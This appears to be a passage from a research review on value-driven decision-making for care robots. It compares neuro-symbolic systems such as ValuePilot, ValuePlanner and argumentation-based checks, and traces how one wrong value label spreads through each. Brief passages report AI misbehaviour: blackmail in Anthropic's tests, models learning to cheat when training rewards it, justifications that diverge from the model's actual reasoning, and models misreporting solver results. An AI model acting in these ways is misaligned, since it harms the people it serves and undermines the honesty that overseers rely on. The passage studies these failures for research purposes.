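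Anthropic achieved these gains by changing the examples models learned from, so the gains need not conflict with Rakshit and colleagues' finding that asking models to reason before answering often made their advice match their stated values less well. The standard for good reasons also matters. Anthropic had answers revised to fit a written document, whereas the model in *Consistency Is Not Validity* judged its own arguments and became less accurate.

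The misconduct in Anthropic's tests was also flagrant. Training on the constitution might carry over from giving advice to avoiding blackmail, yet still leave a care robot unsure how to weigh privacy against safety when there are good reasons for both. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests cover only some possible failures, and that these methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

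Models trained on the constitution answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. The difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. A care home that asked its robot about the robot's values could therefore get different answers depending on how it worded the question.

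## Combining learned judgements with symbolic reasoning

Several recent systems combine learned models with symbolic reasoning, so that people have less to write by hand but can still check part of the decision. A learned model can score how actions affect values, while explicit formulas rank the actions. The model can instead select which values to pursue, while a planner finds the actions. It can also make the whole decision, after which a fixed procedure tests the model's argument.

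### Learned scores and an explicit ranking

*ValuePilot* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that ranks household actions for a particular person. A neural network reads a description of a situation and a possible action, and scores them from −1 to 1 on six values: curiosity, energy, safety, happiness, intimacy and fairness. These scores serve the same purpose as the marks in the AATS, but they also express degree. The person rates the importance of each value from 0 to 1, and fixed formulas combine these ratings with the scores.

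GPT-4 wrote the training situations, suggested ten actions for each and scored them. In a separate session, it had to identify the values each example involved, and the researchers discarded examples where its answer differed from the intended values. Four reviewers removed implausible actions and inconsistent scores. This left 11,938 situations and 100,255 actions.

On new situations, the network's scores were within 0.2 of GPT-4's labels 66.7% of the time, compared with 51.6% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, the best of four language models. The network had an advantage because it had trained on labels from the same source. Those labels may also differ from the judgements of the people affected.

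The ranking step is entirely explicit. Suppose a designer has added privacy to the network's values, and the resident rates privacy 0.8 and safety 0.6. The first formula exaggerates the difference between high and low ratings:

weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (rating − 0.5)))

This gives privacy a weight of 0.95 and safety a weight of 0.73. The next formula adjusts each score according to how closely its size matches the weight:

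adjusted score = 0.7 × score + 0.3 × (1 − | |score| − weight |)

For two of the robot's options at the bathroom door, the results might be:

| Action | Privacy: score → adjusted | Safety: score → adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Knock | 0.2 → 0.21 | 0.2 → 0.28 |
| Enter quietly | −0.5 → −0.19 | 0.6 → 0.68 |

The system then multiplies each adjusted score by a factor that reflects how relevant the value is to the situation. It ranks the actions with a method called PROMETHEE, which compares every pair of actions on each value and adds up the results using the weights. Entering is 0.40 better for safety and 0.40 worse for privacy. If both values are equally relevant, knocking ranks first because privacy has the larger weight. The comparison is almost linear for differences of this size, so the ranking is close to that of a weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

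Anyone can check these formulas and see that, oddly, the second part of the adjustment ignores whether a score is positive or negative. With this resident's weight for privacy, a score of 0 becomes 0.01, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.51, and a score of −0.5 becomes −0.19. The system therefore rewards a gain in privacy two and a half times as much as it penalises an equal loss, although this resident cares a great deal about privacy.

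To test the whole system, the researchers asked 40 people to rate the six values and rank possible actions in 11 household situations. ValuePilot's rankings overlapped with the participants' by 73.2% on average, compared with 69.2% for GPT-5, the best of seven language models. The measure compares the top choice, then the top two, and so on, so a random ranking of ten actions would score 55%. ValuePilot predicted people's first choice 46.1% of the time, compared with 38.0% for GPT-5.

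Removing the person's priorities lowered ValuePilot's overlap the most, to 61.1%. Removing the odd adjustment lowered it to 68.9%, so the adjustment may help predict everyday choices even if it is a poor way to protect someone's privacy.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the lead over GPT-5. Luo, Chen and colleagues chose the 0.3 in the formula because it best matched human choices in their experiments, and they don't mention using a separate group of people to set it. Two of the three other ranking methods they tried did worse than GPT-5 on the same measure.

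### A language model sets subgoals and a planner finds the actions

ValuePilot chooses from a prewritten list of actions. ValuePlanner, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, sets its own goals in a simulated home and plans how to reach them. A "persona" assigns the agent a weight for each of seven values adapted from Schwartz. The researchers dropped power, tradition and universalism, and merged benevolence with conformity, because the home has only one occupant. A designer would have to restore concern for other people before using the system in a care home.

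The agent works in a loop:

1. GPT-4.1 reads the persona and a list of the propositions that are true, then proposes a sequence of subgoals, such as "cup filled with liquid".
2. A second copy of GPT-4.1, the critic, looks for a sequence that would serve the weighted values better. The first copy revises its proposal, and they repeat this up to four times.
3. For each subgoal, a classical planner called Fast Downward searches for a series of actions that achieves it, using operators like those of STRIPS.
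4. If the search fails, GPT-4.1 looks for the mistake, such as placing an object "on" a cupboard instead of "in" it. After a success, it revises the remaining subgoals, for example so that the agent carries two objects at once.

The planner prevents the agent from attempting actions whose conditions don't hold. It stops searching after 15 seconds, so a failed search may only mean that it ran out of time, although Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe a failed search as proof that the subgoal is unreachable.

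The instructions to GPT-4.1 also rule out subgoals about temporary states, such as the agent's location, because these can lead to pointless plans. A care robot with the same instructions could not adopt "robot beside resident" as a subgoal, even if the resident needed company until the nurse arrived.

The researchers tested five personas in a home with 94 objects, starting each persona once rested and once exhausted. They compared ValuePlanner with four other ways of running a language-model agent. ReAct chooses one subgoal at a time. Plan-and-Solve makes a single plan, Reflexion makes one and repairs it after failures, and D2A generates three and picks one.

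| Method | Value gain | Match with persona | Types of action used |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 7.6 | 0.81 | 7.3 |
| Reflexion | 11.5 | 0.76 | 10.5 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 11.8 | 0.79 | 10.6 |
| D2A | 11.9 | 0.75 | 10.1 |
| ValuePlanner | 17.1 | 0.80 | 16.1 |

To calculate value gain, GPT-5 scored how much each step helped or harmed each value, and a program weighted the scores by the persona and added them up. The match score measured how closely the priorities GPT-5 inferred from the agent's behaviour fit the persona, with 1 for a perfect match.

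ValuePlanner achieved the highest value gain, but its behaviour matched its persona no better than ReAct's did, even though ReAct was the simplest method. Value gain is a total, so an agent can raise it by taking more actions, without choosing actions that suit its persona better.

Criticism before acting seemed to raise value gain, which was 12.4 without the critic and 17.1 with four rounds of criticism. Feedback during the plan lowered the rate of failed execution from 5.1% to 3.0%, but value gain was slightly higher without it, at 18.3. Scores varied widely between runs, so the difference in value gain with and without feedback may be due to chance.

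To check GPT-5's scores, 13 people compared pairs of behaviours. Their judgements correlated strongly with the scores, which is some evidence that the scores reflect what people mean by the values.

The planner provides no such evidence, because it proves only that the actions lead to the subgoal in its model, not that the subgoal serves the value. Suppose the persona puts privacy first, and the resident is lying on the bathroom floor with the door open. GPT-4.1 might propose "bathroom door shut", and the planner would return a valid plan for shutting it, even though this would hide the resident from anyone who could help.

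### Checking actions with a second learned model

*Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the symbolic check with another neural network. A language model proposes several actions, the network, called a verifier, scores how well each fits the situation and the person's values, and the system picks the one with the highest score. The system is meant to imitate people, whether or not they behave well. The data are 1.1 million reviews, comments and visits to places by 15,571 users of Yelp, Reddit and Foursquare.

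The system predicted people's ratings of businesses 47% of the time, compared with 43% for the best alternatives. It predicted the kind of place they would visit next 32% of the time, compared with 23%.

The study also found that asking a language model to reason about values repeatedly made simulated people less varied than the real population. GPT-4o-mini proposed actions and reassessed them against a person's values over several rounds. The spread of the simulated people's values fell from 107% of the real population's spread with no rounds to 51% with eight. In a smaller example, GPT-4o played an exhausted IT worker who valued self-direction at 0.9 and pleasure at 0.5, and it almost always chose to go to the gym.

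Zhang, Sun and colleagues argue that a language model used as a judge can miss such caricatures because it shares the bias that produced them. This matters for ValuePlanner because a language model judged that its value gain rose with more rounds of criticism. The study with 13 people reduces the concern but doesn't remove it.

To train the verifier, the researchers generated five candidate actions for each situation and ranked them by how closely their wording resembled a description of what the person did. The verifier may therefore learn how people write as well as what they value. Unlike ValuePlanner's planner, it doesn't check whether an action is possible. Its weights show which values it used, but they don't give a rule that the resident could dispute.

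### Questioning the model's argument

A care home might instead let a language model decide and then test its reasons. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, do this with Walton's argument schemes and their critical questions. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly right answer. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The test has four steps:

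1. The model reaches a verdict. The researchers separate its reasoning before the verdict from the justification it then gives to the reader.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the main scheme in each text, usually from a list of thirteen, and adapts that scheme's critical questions to the dilemma.
3. The model answers the questions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judge whether the answers are reasonable, relevant and sufficient to support the verdict.

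If a robot cited safety to justify opening the bathroom door, for example, it might have to explain why knocking would not be enough. The test doesn't require a particular verdict, so an argument from duty can do as well as one from consequences.

The judges found a failure in 18.2% of the defences, and more than two-thirds of the failures came from two models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 54.8% of the time and Llama 3.3 failed 50.6%, while the other seven models ranged from 1.0% to 12.8%. Llama's rate is partly due to answers in the wrong format.

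The models contradicted themselves or abandoned their argument in only 2.1% of cases. Weak defences more often qualified the original claim with words such as "may" and "could". Qualifying a claim can improve an argument, as when a robot concedes that it shouldn't open the door if the resident answers. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring can't distinguish a justified concession from an evasive one.

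The justification and the reasoning used different schemes in 20% to 42% of dilemmas, depending on the model. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning but 16% of the justifications, so a family that read only the robot's justification could overestimate how much consequences had mattered. The researchers could not make this comparison for GPT-5.4, because its reasoning is encrypted, and had only summaries of the reasoning for Claude and Gemini.

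A successful defence also doesn't show that the model would repeat its decision, since the same team found that rewording a situation could reverse what models did.

In this test, the schemes and their questions are the symbolic part, and language models apply them. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) gives formal reasoning a larger role. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each a strength, and a formula computes the decision from the arguments and their strengths. People can change a strength or add an argument, and the program recalculates. Because the decision is computed from the arguments shown, the explanation can't differ from the reasoning, as it can when a model justifies its own verdict.

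Whether formal argumentation improves decisions depends on the task. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) compared several methods on debates and fact-checking. One method did best on the debates, while a different one improved fact-checking.

### Following one wrong label

Suppose one option is described as "the robot enters quietly so as not to disturb the resident". A learned model might score this action 0.5 for privacy instead of −0.5 because the wording suggests respect, even though the resident has not consented.

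In ValuePilot's formulas, the adjusted score for privacy would rise from −0.19 to 0.51, so entering would beat knocking on both values and rank first. The formulas would work as designed, but the mistake in the score would affect the decision. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* reports a controlled version of this effect. The 2026 study corrupted the labels given to an exact reasoning program and found that the label errors accounted for all the lost accuracy.

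Someone could notice the mistake by looking at the scores before the ranking, since a plus for privacy looks strange beside an unannounced entry to an occupied bathroom. The decision alone may not reveal the mistake, because entering would be right if the resident had fallen, even with the wrong label. Similarly, *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) found that networks trained on a program's final answers learned to output labels for things that weren't in the image, because this led to the correct answer.

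Missing labels can also bias decisions unnoticed. *On the Quest for an NLP-Driven Framework for Value-Based Decision-Making* (Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez, 2025) simulated voters choosing between two British parties. A language model read a summary of each party's ideology and scored which of 19 values it promoted or demoted. A formula then subtracted each voter's opposition to a party from their support for it.

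The model detected some demoted values for the Conservatives but none for Labour, so nothing was subtracted for Labour. Among 200 voters with clear left-wing or right-wing priorities, 98% still voted as expected. The problem appeared only among 250 voters with random priorities, because those without a strong leaning tended towards Labour.

In ValuePlanner, the same misunderstanding of privacy could produce the subgoal "bathroom door open", and the planner would easily find actions to achieve it. If the door were locked, the search would fail, but the feedback prompts GPT-4.1 to look for a wrong proposition or object, not a wrong value. GPT-4.1 might then propose unlocking the door. The critic is more likely to notice the mistake, but it is the same model working from the same definitions.

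Other systems that pair language models with exact solvers share this weakness. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) points out that a solver returns an error message for malformed input, but not for a well-formed mistranslation of the problem. The model can also misreport the solver's result, and *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025) reports cases of this. A robot could therefore reason correctly and still give the resident the wrong explanation.

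The verifier of Zhang, Sun and colleagues might give the entry a low score if people in its data seldom behaved that way, but the score would reflect how unusual the behaviour was, not the missing consent.

Critical questions test the label most directly, because one of them is whether the goal promotes the value. The robot would have to explain how entering without consent protects the resident's privacy, but a judge that shared the misunderstanding could still accept a fluent answer. In the test by Henselmans and colleagues, people reviewed only the 10.4% of cases where the two judges disagreed about a failure, so nobody would have caught a mistake that both judges made. In ArgLLM-App, the resident could add the missing objection and see whether the decision changed.

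Formal verification that starts after the labelling doesn't catch errors in the labels. *CPUNeSy* (2026) warns that a model can misread a clinical note even when the inference that follows passes verification. It recommends showing users the source text and marking which answers the system has checked. In the care home, staff could then compare the label with the sentence about entering quietly.

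A program could catch the error if it also had the rule "entering an occupied bathroom without consent demotes privacy", which contradicts the label. In *From Errors to Proofs*, when a model's constraints can't all be true, a program finds a minimal conflicting set and returns it to the model for repair. A similar check could return the rule and the label together. But someone would have to write the rule, and the state would have to record whether the resident had consented.
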